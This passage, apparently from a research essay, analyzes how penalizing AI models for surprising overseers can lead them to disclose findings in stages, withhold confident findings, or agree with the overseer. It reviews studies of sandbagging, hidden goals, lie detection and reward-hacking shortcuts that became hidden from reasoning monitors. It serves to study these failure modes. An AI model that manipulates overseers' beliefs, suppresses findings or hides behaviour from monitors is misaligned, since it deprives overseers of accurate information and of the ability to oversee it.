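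| KL divergence of the new belief from the old | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Square root of the change | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Only changes above 0.25 | Penalized | No penalty |

If the penalty is the change raised to a power a, then splitting a total change D into n equal steps gives:

total penalty = n × (D/n)^a = D^a × n^(1 − a)

The total penalty falls with more steps if a is above 1 and rises if a is below 1. KL divergence, the usual measure of belief shift, behaves much like the squared change. For a move from 10% to 90%, splitting the change into n equal steps divides the total KL divergence by exactly n. A model penalized this way could therefore lower its penalty by revealing the truth in steps, and with enough messages it could make the penalty arbitrarily small.

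Measurement error limits how much a model can reduce the penalty by revealing the truth in steps. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests how AI agents update their beliefs, describes how random errors in measured beliefs inflate their apparent movement. If the penalty is the squared change in belief, each step adds twice the variance of the error. When the overseer's stated beliefs are typically off by 5 points, each message adds 0.005, and the total penalty for n messages is 0.64/n + 0.005n. The total is lowest with 11 messages, at about 0.11, which is still far less than the 0.645 for a single message.

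With a surprisal penalty, whether revealing C in steps helps the model depends on what the designer counts. If only the assertion of C counts, the model can use hints to raise the overseer's belief to 70% and then assert C at a surprisal of 0.36 instead of 2.30. If every word counts, splitting a text doesn't lower the penalty. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so the surprisals add up to the same total. But counting every word brings back the heavy penalties for exact figures.

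A designer could instead measure belief only before and after the conversation. The squared penalty would then be 0.64 no matter how many messages the model used. The model could still lower the penalty by spreading the news over several conversations if each began with a fresh measurement.

A model might also reveal the truth in steps without planning to. With the squared penalties used earlier and λ = 1, the best single report lies halfway between the model's belief and the overseer's. Suppose a model that is 95% sure of C has learned only this rule, and the overseer keeps asking and adopts each report as its new belief. The model first reports 52.5%, then 74%, 84% and 90%. Training on single answers could therefore produce gradual disclosure, provided the model tracks the overseer's current belief.

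### What a rational overseer would infer

In the four-step example, each message raises the overseer's belief by 20 points, and the overseer never wonders why the messages all move it in the same direction. A rational overseer who expected the next message to raise their belief would raise it immediately, so their current belief equals the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

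Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this property to limit how much beliefs should move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes, and define uncertainty as p(1 − p) for a belief p. If one message changes the belief from p to p′, a little algebra gives:

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the schedule of messages. An overseer who starts at 10% and ends certain either way has an expected total movement of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The same argument applies to KL divergence, where the expected total is about 0.33.

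This limits how the model can reveal the truth in steps. Suppose it first gives a hint that raises the overseer's belief in C from 10% to 50%, and then reveals the truth. A rational overseer will stop at 50% only if half of the model's hints are false alarms. If C is true in 10 out of 100 questions and the model hints at it in all 10, it must also hint at C in 10 of the 90 questions where C is false. In the remaining 80, the overseer hears no hint and concludes that the drug works.

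| Average squared movement | C is true | C is false | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in one message | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Hint first, then the truth | 0.41 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

Revealing C in steps halves the penalty when C is true, but the penalties for false alarms cancel that reduction. A model in training would learn to stop giving false alarms, because the penalty for one is 0.41, while the penalty for saying at once that the drug works is 0.01. But if the model hints at C only when C is true, an overseer who knows this will infer C from the hint. Their belief then jumps straight to 100%, and the model receives the full penalty of 0.81.

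*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) makes the same point about good news. A sender who would like to deliver good news in equal pieces and bad news all at once can't do so if listeners know the plan, because they will conclude that the news is good when they hear no bad news in the first period. In one of the paper's examples, the best schedule raises a listener's belief in the good outcome from 50% to 56%, 63%, 72%, 83% and finally 100%. This works because, when the outcome is bad, the sender follows the same path until revealing the truth at a random moment.

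If the penalty is on the absolute change in a rational overseer's belief, revealing the truth in steps raises the expected penalty. The expected total is 0.18 for one message and 0.26 for a hint followed by the truth, because false alarms move the overseer's belief up and then down again. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) define surprise similarly, as the distance between the current belief and the last period's, and study how a novelist or a game show can give an audience as much of it as possible. Ely told Dubner in *How to Create Suspense* that the ability to change someone's beliefs is a scarce resource to be used economically. Revealing everything at once produces the least surprise of this kind, so it is the best schedule for a model that has to keep such surprise low.

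A penalty that ignores small changes fails even with a rational overseer. Suppose it covers only changes above 25 points, and the overseer's belief in C starts at 10%. The model can send a series of noisy reports that each move that belief up or down by 10 points, until it reaches 0% or 100%. No report triggers the penalty, so the model has no reason to abandon the schedule. Each report adds 0.01 to the sum of squared changes in belief, which has an expected total of 0.09, so reaching certainty takes nine reports on average. When C is true, it takes an average of 33, and some of those reports have to point away from C.

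### Overseers who take each message at face value

Apart from this case, revealing the truth in steps helps the model only if the overseer doesn't anticipate this strategy. Some evidence suggests that people do fail to anticipate it. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, model a reader who treats overlapping messages as independent evidence, a mistake that several earlier experiments found in real people.

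Suppose the model has a single trial that favours C by 3 to 1, which should raise the overseer's belief from 10% to 25%. The model instead presents the trial four times, as the trial itself, a news report about it, a review that includes it and a comment on the review. An overseer who counts each as new evidence goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and the total squared penalty is 0.17. A model that presents independent evidence of 81 to 1 in one message also brings the overseer to 90%, but its penalty is 0.64, almost four times as high, even though its evidence justifies the change.

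Levy and colleagues show how much a sender who wants to mislead can gain by sending more messages. Their reader starts at even odds, and the sender wants the reader to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one message, half the time with three, and two-thirds of the time with ten. The success rate approaches 100% as the number of messages grows. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, because the sender can plan the whole pattern of messages in advance and the reader suspects no connection between them.

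Splitting independent evidence across several messages can also make it more persuasive. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose an overseer treats evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 as if it were 4 to 1, and evidence of 81 to 1 as if it were only 20 to 1. One strong message would raise their confidence in a claim from 10% to 69%, while four weak ones with the same combined strength would raise it to 97%.

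Forgetting has the opposite effect. If each message halves the log-odds of the overseer's earlier belief, one strong message brings them to 96%, while four weak ones bring them to only 87%.

LLM overseers do not update rationally either. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons, which should not happen if the model is rational. The tests used forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and decisions on academic papers, and a separate LLM judged the beliefs expressed in the text. Across models and ways of reasoning, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the right answer was known, a stronger drift was associated with less accurate conclusions.

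An LLM judge with this habit would tend to slide back towards "the drug works" while its belief in C was low, which would make staging harder at first. Once its belief in C passed the middle of the scale, the habit would tend to push it towards C instead. However, He and colleagues studied models thinking through a question or debating a copy of themselves, so their results don't show how an LLM judge would respond to staging.

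### Looking for predictable drift

A developer can look for staging by checking whether overseers' beliefs drift predictably. Suppose that in many conversations the overseer initially gives a claim a 10% probability, and that 10% of such claims are true. A rational overseer's belief should reach 90% in at most one in nine of these conversations. If it reaches 90% in half of them, the overseers are not updating rationally.

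A rational observer's belief can rise smoothly, so a single smooth rise proves nothing. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises a rational observer's belief in victory, and if there are enough days, the total squared movement can be close to zero. An overseer's belief could move in a similar way as they read trials one at a time, if any trial might have settled the question in the drug's favour but none did.

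Augenblick and Rabin's main test, which compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty, would detect staging poorly. Uncertainty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so moving from one to the other doesn't reduce it, and all the movement counts as excess. The excess is 0.64 for one message and 0.16 for four equal steps, which makes the staged version look more rational. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one particular answer.

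A developer can check for staging more directly by testing whether one change in the overseer's belief predicts the next. A rational overseer's changes should not predict each other, but under staging one rise tends to be followed by another. Measurement error can hide this pattern, because a report that is too high will usually be followed by a lower one. An overseer who learns slowly can also produce the pattern without any staging, by taking several messages to absorb what the model said in the first. A developer who finds the pattern therefore still has to read the conversations to see when the model disclosed the evidence.

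### Why a listener may want bad news at once

Revealing an unwelcome truth in steps may upset people more than revealing it all at once. *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news* (Duraj and He, 2024) models a listener whose reaction grows less than in proportion to the size of the news, so two small disappointments hurt more than one of the same total size.

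Suppose the overseer hopes that the drug works, and that the pain of bad news is the square root of the change in belief. A fall in confidence from 90% to 10% causes 0.89 units of pain if it happens all at once and a total of 1.79 if it happens in four equal steps, so the overseer would rather hear all the bad news immediately.

Duraj and He describe a student who has applied to a summer programme that emails successful applicants during the first week of February. Each day without an email is a small piece of bad news, so the student sets up a filter that holds back any email from the programme until the end of the week. This spares the student several small disappointments, even if the news turns out to be good.

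The model also predicts that people who are not much more sensitive to losses than to gains will prefer to get good news in stages and bad news all at once. In an experiment that Duraj and He cite, 59% of participants chose gradual information over an immediate answer when good news came gradually and bad news all at once, compared with 40% when the pattern was reversed. Two other experiments on related preferences had conflicting results, so the evidence is mixed.

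If human raters respond to unwelcome conclusions in this way, their ratings would favour revealing the truth all at once, while an explicit KL penalty would favour revealing it in steps. But the listener in the model reacts to news about their own future and cannot act on it, so a rater may react differently to a surprising factual claim.

The same curve also gives a well-meaning sender a reason to offer false hope. Suppose a listener thinks a drug is equally likely to work or fail, and the sender knows that it fails. Telling the truth now causes a loss of 0.71. Saying that the drug works brings a gain of 0.71, then a loss of 1.00 when the truth comes out, for a net loss of 0.29. Duraj and He show that a rational listener will see through this and end up no better off than if the sender had said nothing. In this example, the sender can be credible only if losses hurt more than about 2.4 times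 as much as equal gains please.

A penalty based only on surprise doesn't reward pleasant news, so raising false hope would only increase the total penalty. If graders also reward pleasant answers, false hope could earn credit.

### Training over several turns

Researchers have rewarded models, rather than penalized them, for changing beliefs over several turns. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to persuade a simulated person, played by a larger Qwen3 model. After each reply, they asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation, including whether it felt more open to the proposal. They computed a receptiveness score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and added a quarter of any change in that score to the persuader's reward.

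Splitting the change into steps doesn't increase a reward of this kind, because rises and falls cancel and the total depends only on the first and last scores. A surprise penalty counts both rises and falls, so they don't cancel, and because it squares each change, the total also depends on the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues also rewarded the final decision, with +3 for full acceptance and −3 for rejection. Otherwise, the persuader could have kept making the listener more receptive without ever asking for a decision. On 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time. The best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model reached 25.8%. Rejection rates were similar, between 4% and 11%, so the models differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision.

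This shows that turn-by-turn rewards for belief change can alter how a model conducts a conversation, and staging would require such a change. No experiment appears to show a model learning to stage its disclosures because of a surprise penalty. The incentive follows from the arithmetic, but it is unknown how readily models would learn to act on it.

To avoid the penalty by revealing a truth in steps, a model would have to predict how far each message will shift the overseer's belief. Shen and colleagues found language models only moderately good at predicting belief change. So if the penalty applies to shifts of more than 25 points, a message meant to cause a 20-point shift could cause a larger one and trigger it.

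Real people's beliefs also tend not to rise in even steps. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate a statement after every message from GPT-5, which was trying to change their minds. They sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups: 44 in which the person's belief barely changed, and 40 in which it changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. But GPT-5 had no reason to go slowly, so a model that tried to change beliefs in small steps might produce a different pattern.

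Developers who train models on simulated overseers may get misleading results. In the same study, an LLM judge scored conversations for human-likeness out of 100. Real people scored 80, ordinary LLMs playing people scored about 65, and a simulator that kept an explicit record of related beliefs scored 81. The ordinary LLM was also too easily moved by a naive persuader. A model trained against that LLM could learn to reveal unwelcome truths at a pace that works on the simulator but not on people.

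Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, found another difference between real and simulated conversations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect persuasion. The clearest signs came around the middle of human conversations about donating to charity, but in the last one or two turns of conversations written by LLMs. Some of this difference reflects the format, since the human conversations began with small talk and ended with goodbyes. Such probes might help a developer monitor drift in overseers' beliefs without repeatedly asking about them, though nobody has tested the probes on staged disclosure.

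Researchers could also test staged disclosure on simulated overseers with known habits. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to imitate listeners who follow different rules for updating their beliefs. Some are rational, while others distort the evidence or favour conclusions they like. If a model staged its disclosures only with certain listeners, researchers could see which habits it was exploiting.

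### Honest pacing

Good teachers also reveal surprising conclusions in steps. A teacher might explain why the early trials were unreliable before saying that the drug does not work, because a student who heard the conclusion first might dismiss it. The student's belief in the conclusion could rise from 10% to 90% in the same four steps as under strategic staging, so a penalty that depends only on beliefs would be the same in both cases. A square-root penalty would remove the incentive to stage, but it would also penalize the teacher who used four steps twice as much as one who stated the conclusion at once.

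One difference between honest teaching and avoiding the penalty is whether the model gives its conclusion when asked. Suppose the overseer is 30% confident that the drug doesn't work, and interrupts the explanation to ask whether it does. An honest teacher says that it almost certainly doesn't, then resumes explaining. If that answer raises the overseer's confidence straight to 90%, the squared penalty is 0.36, compared with a total of 0.12 for getting there in three equal steps. Training on the penalty therefore encourages the model to dodge the question. Developers could test for this by interrupting conversations at random points and comparing the model's answers with those it gives an overseer who already believes the conclusion.

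Overseers won't always know to ask, so it also matters whether they learn the conclusion in time to act on it. Suppose a clinic starts 100 new patients on the drug each week, and its director will stop once they are 80% sure that it does not work. If the model spreads the news over four weekly messages, the decision comes three weeks later and 300 more patients start the drug. If the four messages arrive within a few minutes, the delay does no harm. Duraj and He's analysis leaves out the harm from delay because the listener in their model cannot act on the news.

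A conversation may also end before the model reaches its conclusion. If the overseer has a 20% chance of leaving after each message, only 51% of conversations reach the fourth message. In the rest, the overseer leaves with some doubts about the drug but never learns that the model is 95% sure it does not work.

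## When does a model withhold a finding it is confident of?

A model can also withhold its conclusion from the start. It might leave C out of an otherwise full review of the drug, decline to answer, or reply "I don't know". Leaving out a relevant finding it is confident of is suppression. A surprise penalty favors suppression whenever the penalty for stating the finding would exceed the reward for being right.

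### The price of speaking

Give the model three choices: assert C (that the drug does not work), assert that the drug works, or say nothing. Suppose a grader later learns the truth and gives 1 for a correct claim, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for silence, then subtracts λ times the surprisal of the claim. The overseer still gives C a probability of 10%. For a model that believes C with probability m, the expected rewards are:

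assert C: 2m − 1 − 2.30λ

assert that the drug works: 1 − 2m − 0.11λ

say nothing: 0

A model that is 95% sure of C expects 0.90 − 2.30λ for asserting it, so it does so only if λ is below 0.39. More evidence hardly helps, because even a model that is certain would assert C only if λ were below 0.43. The first model expects to lose at least 0.90 by saying that the drug works, so when λ is above 0.39 it does best to say nothing.

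Below the limit, the penalty raises the confidence a model needs to report a finding, but by more for some findings than for others. At λ = 0.3, the model must be 84.5% sure to say that the drug fails, but only 51.6% sure to say that it works.

Some researchers deliberately raise the confidence a model needs before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer then earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. With a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Both papers state the threshold in the prompt and apply it to every possible answer. A surprise penalty sets a different, unstated threshold for each claim, depending on what the overseer already believed.

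Models learn to decline to answer when training scores that higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to admit when they don't know something, using the same scores of 1, 0 and −1 but no surprise penalty. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from declining about 15% of them to declining 45%. Its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

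The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of them is correct, it scores higher than saying nothing, and the model learns to answer, unless the surprise penalty is large. At λ = 0.5, a correct assertion of C scores −0.15 and saying nothing scores 0, so the model learns to say nothing even when its answer would be correct.

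This might be hard to undo. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 can create early in training. Once every sampled answer is a refusal, they all score the same and learning stops. If a developer noticed that C was missing and lowered λ, the model might still not report C, because training can't reward an answer that the model no longer produces.

### Fewer checks and gentler scores

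So far, the grader has checked every claim. If graders check only a share w of claims, and unchecked claims earn nothing, the limit shrinks in proportion. For a model that is 95% sure:

speak only if λ < 0.39w

With one claim in ten checked, the limit is 0.039. With no checks, any penalty makes silence the best choice, even for a model that agrees with the overseer, because "the drug works" still has a surprisal of 0.11 and the model can't earn a reward to offset the penalty.

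Graders who dislike silence may give unchecked answers some credit for looking helpful. Suppose that credit is 0.2 and graders check one claim in ten. Then, for any λ between 0.08 and 0.85, the model does best by saying that the drug works, although it is 95% sure that the drug doesn't.

Dropping the −1 for mistakes has a similar effect. A wrong claim then scores 0, the same as silence, before the surprise penalty, so the model may make a claim that has only a small chance of being right. A model that is 95% sure of C asserts it up to λ = 0.41, says that the drug works between 0.41 and 0.47, and stays silent above 0.47. The middle range is narrow because the claim that the drug works has only a 5% chance of being right. For a model that is 80% sure of C, that range runs from 0.27 to 1.90.

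Penalizing silence as much as a mistake also encourages guessing. When Wei and colleagues scored both refusals and wrong answers −1, refusals fell to nearly zero and Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.2% of the same questions wrongly. If a surprise penalty were added, the model's natural guess would be the answer the overseer expects. To avoid both false agreement and silence, a designer therefore has to lower λ or check more claims, as well as adjust the score for silence.

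### Which findings go missing

Under a given penalty, the model first stops reporting the true claims that the overseer thought least likely. These are also the claims the overseer would gain most from hearing, as measured by the log score. This standard measure of a belief's quality is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out to be true. If C is true, an overseer who gave it 10% scores −2.30. If the model convinces them completely, their score rises to 0. The gain of 2.30 equals the surprisal of C, so the penalty for reporting a true claim is λ times the most the overseer could gain from hearing it.

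Suppose two clinic directors will each stop prescribing the drug once they think it more likely than not that it fails. The first gives C a probability of 70% and has already stopped, so the finding would change nothing. The second gives it 10% and is still prescribing. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for reporting the finding is 0.18 with the first director and 1.15 with the second. The model's expected reward for accuracy is 0.90, so it reports the finding to the first director, who doesn't need it, and withholds it from the second, who does.

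A supporter of the penalty could reply that surprising claims should face a higher bar because the overseer may have good reasons to doubt them. If those reasons are separate from the model's evidence, the bar should be 1 minus the overseer's prior, by the earlier rule from Bayes' theorem. The table compares that bar with the one the penalty creates when graders check every claim.

| Overseer's prior | Bar from Bayes' theorem | Bar at λ = 0.2 | Bar at λ = 0.4 |
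|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | No confidence is enough |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |

Strong enough evidence can always clear the bar set by Bayes' theorem. The penalty can set a bar above 100%, which no evidence can clear, but at λ = 0.2 its bar is too low for claims with a prior of 10% or 1%. If the overseer's doubts come from material the model has already read, the right bar is 50% in every row.

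The case for a surprise penalty is stronger when the model makes many mistakes and overseers believe whatever it asserts. Suppose overseers give each of 10,000 claims a 1% probability of being true, and the model is right 95% of the time. It will correctly assert 95 of the 100 true claims and wrongly assert 495 of the false ones, so silence prevents about five false alarms for every true finding it loses. If the prior is 10% instead, the model makes 950 correct assertions and 450 wrong ones, and silence loses about two true findings for every false alarm it prevents. Even in the 1% case, overseers who treated an assertion as a reason to check the claim, rather than as an answer, would do better to hear all 590.

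### What an overseer can infer from silence

An overseer who understands the penalty may be able to interpret silence. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time says "the drug works" when it reaches that conclusion and says nothing when it finds that the drug doesn't work. Silence is then as informative as stating the finding, and it raises a rational overseer's belief that the drug doesn't work from 10% to 68%. A penalty on belief shift would be the same in both cases, so the model would gain nothing by staying silent.

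In practice, a model's silence is harder to interpret because it can have other causes. If the model has no useful data on half of the questions and reports nothing on those either, silence raises the overseer's belief only to 17%. In a long review, the overseer might not notice that anything was missing.

Models often conceal things clumsily. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested models told to protect a secret number. When the models produced other numbers, they avoided the secret one, which made it easier to identify. With Claude Opus 4.6, the most emphatic instruction caused the strongest avoidance and the most leakage, while casual wording caused almost no avoidance, and an attacker could do no better than guess. A reader might likewise become suspicious of a review that covers a drug's price, dosage and side effects but not whether it works. However, the attack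 works by finding a gap in a known set of possible numbers, and an overseer seldom has a list of every finding a review could contain.

### Withheld or lost?

When a penalized model stops asserting C, it may still conclude from the trials that the drug fails but not say so, or training may have changed it so that it no longer reaches that conclusion. Its answers could look the same either way. An overseer may be able to recover a withheld finding by asking in a different way, but if the model no longer reaches the conclusion, somebody else has to read the trials.

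To test whether a model withheld C, a researcher could remove the pressure to do so by giving it the same trials and describing an overseer who already expects C. If the model now asserts C, it probably withheld the finding before. The researcher would still have to rule out flattery by repeating the test with trials in which the drug succeeds. The researcher could also look for behaviour that depends on believing C. A model that never mentions C but keeps advising the clinic to order something else may still believe it.

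Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows from a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger response to it. Dingeto recorded a model's activations as it read each option of a multiple-choice question. On questions the model was known to answer correctly, Dingeto averaged the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. On new questions, the model appears to recognize as correct the option whose activations point furthest in the direction of that average difference.

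Eight models were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not know. It also worked on models trained to underperform, with accuracies of 0.85 to 0.93 in the clearest cases. Dingeto then removed knowledge from one model by "unlearning", training meant to erase it. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer.

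The drug question suits this method poorly because it has only two answers, so a probe can find the true answer by detecting which one the model is about to give and choosing the other. One such probe scored 0.985, but fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. Dingeto therefore used questions with more than two options.

The method also cannot distinguish a lost belief from one the model never had, so a researcher needs a copy of the model from before the penalty. A lost belief may also be recoverable, since a little further training can restore some unlearned knowledge. A bigger problem is that when Dingeto trained a model to evade the test, the signal disappeared but the model could still answer. A surprise penalty does not directly train a model to evade such a test, but nobody appears to have checked whether a belief stays readable after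 long training with one.

### Getting models to report what they know

The best-known attempt to recover concealed knowledge from several kinds of model comes from Anthropic. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, built five testbeds from versions of the company's Claude models. In each, they had some evidence that the model knew the truth:

| Testbed | What the model said | Evidence that it knew better |
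|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Wrong answers to users who implied they would do harm | It answered the same questions correctly when they were neutral |
| Password lock | Wrong solutions to maths problems | It solved them when the prompt contained a password |
| Secret side constraint | That it knew of no secret instruction | It followed the encrypted instruction in other replies |
| Auditing game | That it had no hidden goal | Unusual prompts drew out text that described the goal |
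| MASK | False statements that suited an assigned role | It told the truth in a separate conversation without the role |

The evidence is weaker for some testbeds than others. The password-locked model had learned to imitate a less capable model whenever the password was missing, so it might have believed its wrong solutions. To check, Wang and colleagues had it continue the conversation as the user. The simulated user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. The auditing-game model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers were unsure how well it understood its own goal.

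The researchers used no labelled examples from the testbeds, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer. A surprise penalty is also most tempting for such questions. Without help, the models were honest on 27% of queries on average. The researchers then trained them, with no separate reward for confessing, on unrelated examples in which a model admits to harmful instructions or earlier lies, and honesty rose to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

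The best method reached about 80% or more on three testbeds but was least effective on the auditing game, where honesty training achieved 36% and prompting 10%. More elaborate techniques did worse overall. For example, adding random noise to a model's activations helped little except with the password-locked model.

Asking a model about its own earlier answer also worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues showed each model its own transcripts and asked whether they contained falsehoods. The model gave a lie a higher falsehood rating than an honest answer about 82% of the time, and 88% after the best honesty method. Training a model to lie in one situation had not reliably taught it to defend the lie in another. An overseer who suspects suppression could therefore show the model its own review in a new conversation and ask what it left out. This would be less promising if the surprise penalty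 had also covered follow-up questions during training, because the model would have learned to give expected answers to those too.

Later work gives reasons for caution about lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector that fails on such a model may have had no lie to find. They built 13 models with verified hidden beliefs, and detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models that were only told to lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real lies by open models and found that the detectors barely beat simple prompts on new kinds of lie.

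Basani, Tan and Li argue that further training may erase the lying habit researchers have just installed, so the model becomes honest for reasons that have little to do with the honesty method. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this and trained the same models on unrelated code, instructions and web text, which helped clearly less than the honesty examples. Erasure could therefore explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. An overseer who only wants to hear about the drug might not care why the model started to speak, but the reason matters for predicting whether the method would work on a model that had learned to stay silent over a long period of ordinary training, where the habit might be harder to remove.

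None of the testbeds used a surprise penalty, and most involved false statements rather than omissions. They show that models can give answers that contradict information they hold, and that simple methods recover some of that information.

### Pressure on a model's reasoning

A training run at Google shows how training can make a model disclose a behaviour less often without reducing the behaviour itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google wanted to estimate the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. It looked for shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the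 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Shortcuts do not seem to have become rarer, because features of the solutions associated with them became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

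In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but a comparison with one small run is limited support.

The pressure in this run did not come from a surprise penalty, and a developer has good reason to stop shortcuts. In the drug case, there is nothing wrong with the model's belief in C, and training penalizes the model for reporting it. But the model could similarly learn to stop mentioning C while still acting on it, for example by steering patients to another drug without explaining why.

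If the penalty applied only to the final answer, the model's reasoning might still reveal C. If the overseer also penalized surprising reasoning, a model that was 95% sure of C would have an incentive to leave C out of its reasoning too. Google tries to keep its models' reasoning informative by not training directly against the monitors that read it, according to a policy quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz thinks indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor.

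## Can training discourage manipulation without rewarding agreement?

A surprise penalty lowers a model's reward because of its conclusion, however good the evidence. A designer could base the reward on something else, such as a proof, a later outcome or the way the model argues. The agreement penalty described earlier is another alternative, but it requires someone who already knows that the user is wrong. The others require less, but each leaves some of the incentive to echo the overseer's beliefs.

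### Waiving the penalty for claims that someone can check

The simplest fix is to drop the penalty whenever a reliable check confirms the claim. In mathematics, the check can come from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. Two AI results from autumn 2026 suggest how well this could work, because both contradicted what many experts had expected.

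One case concerns matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. It cannot fall below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described reaching 2 as the goal and traced opinions about it to "a sense of how the world should be". Andreas Maier noted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. That month, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

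If an overseer had given a 10% probability to the exponent being above 2, a model reporting 9/4 would have lost at least 2.30λ, and a model reporting 2 only 0.11λ. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun argued for the wrong answer, that the exponent is 2. Sun and OpenAI cannot both be right, and OpenAI's result has a Lean proof. In a separate audit, three proof checkers accepted it for algorithms that do not use division. With a waiver, the model reporting 9/4 would lose nothing.

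The other result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the refutation on 16 October 2026 and the company checked it in Lean the next day. The Standard interviewed three specialists in *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated. If an overseer like Paturi had given the refutation a probability of 5% and one like Williams had given it 70%, the model's penalty for the same proof would have been 3.00λ with the first and 0.36λ with the second, even though the result of a Lean check doesn't depend on who reads the proof.

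Experts have been willing to rely on such checks before they understand the proofs. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026), covered the refutation on 28 October, and a post four days later began with the assumption that the recent AI proofs were correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen had not yet digested an AI proof of a problem he had left open in 2016, but he presumed it was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version. Just after OpenAI's large October release, Aaronson wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that almost nobody had understood any of its proofs and that only some came with Lean certificates.

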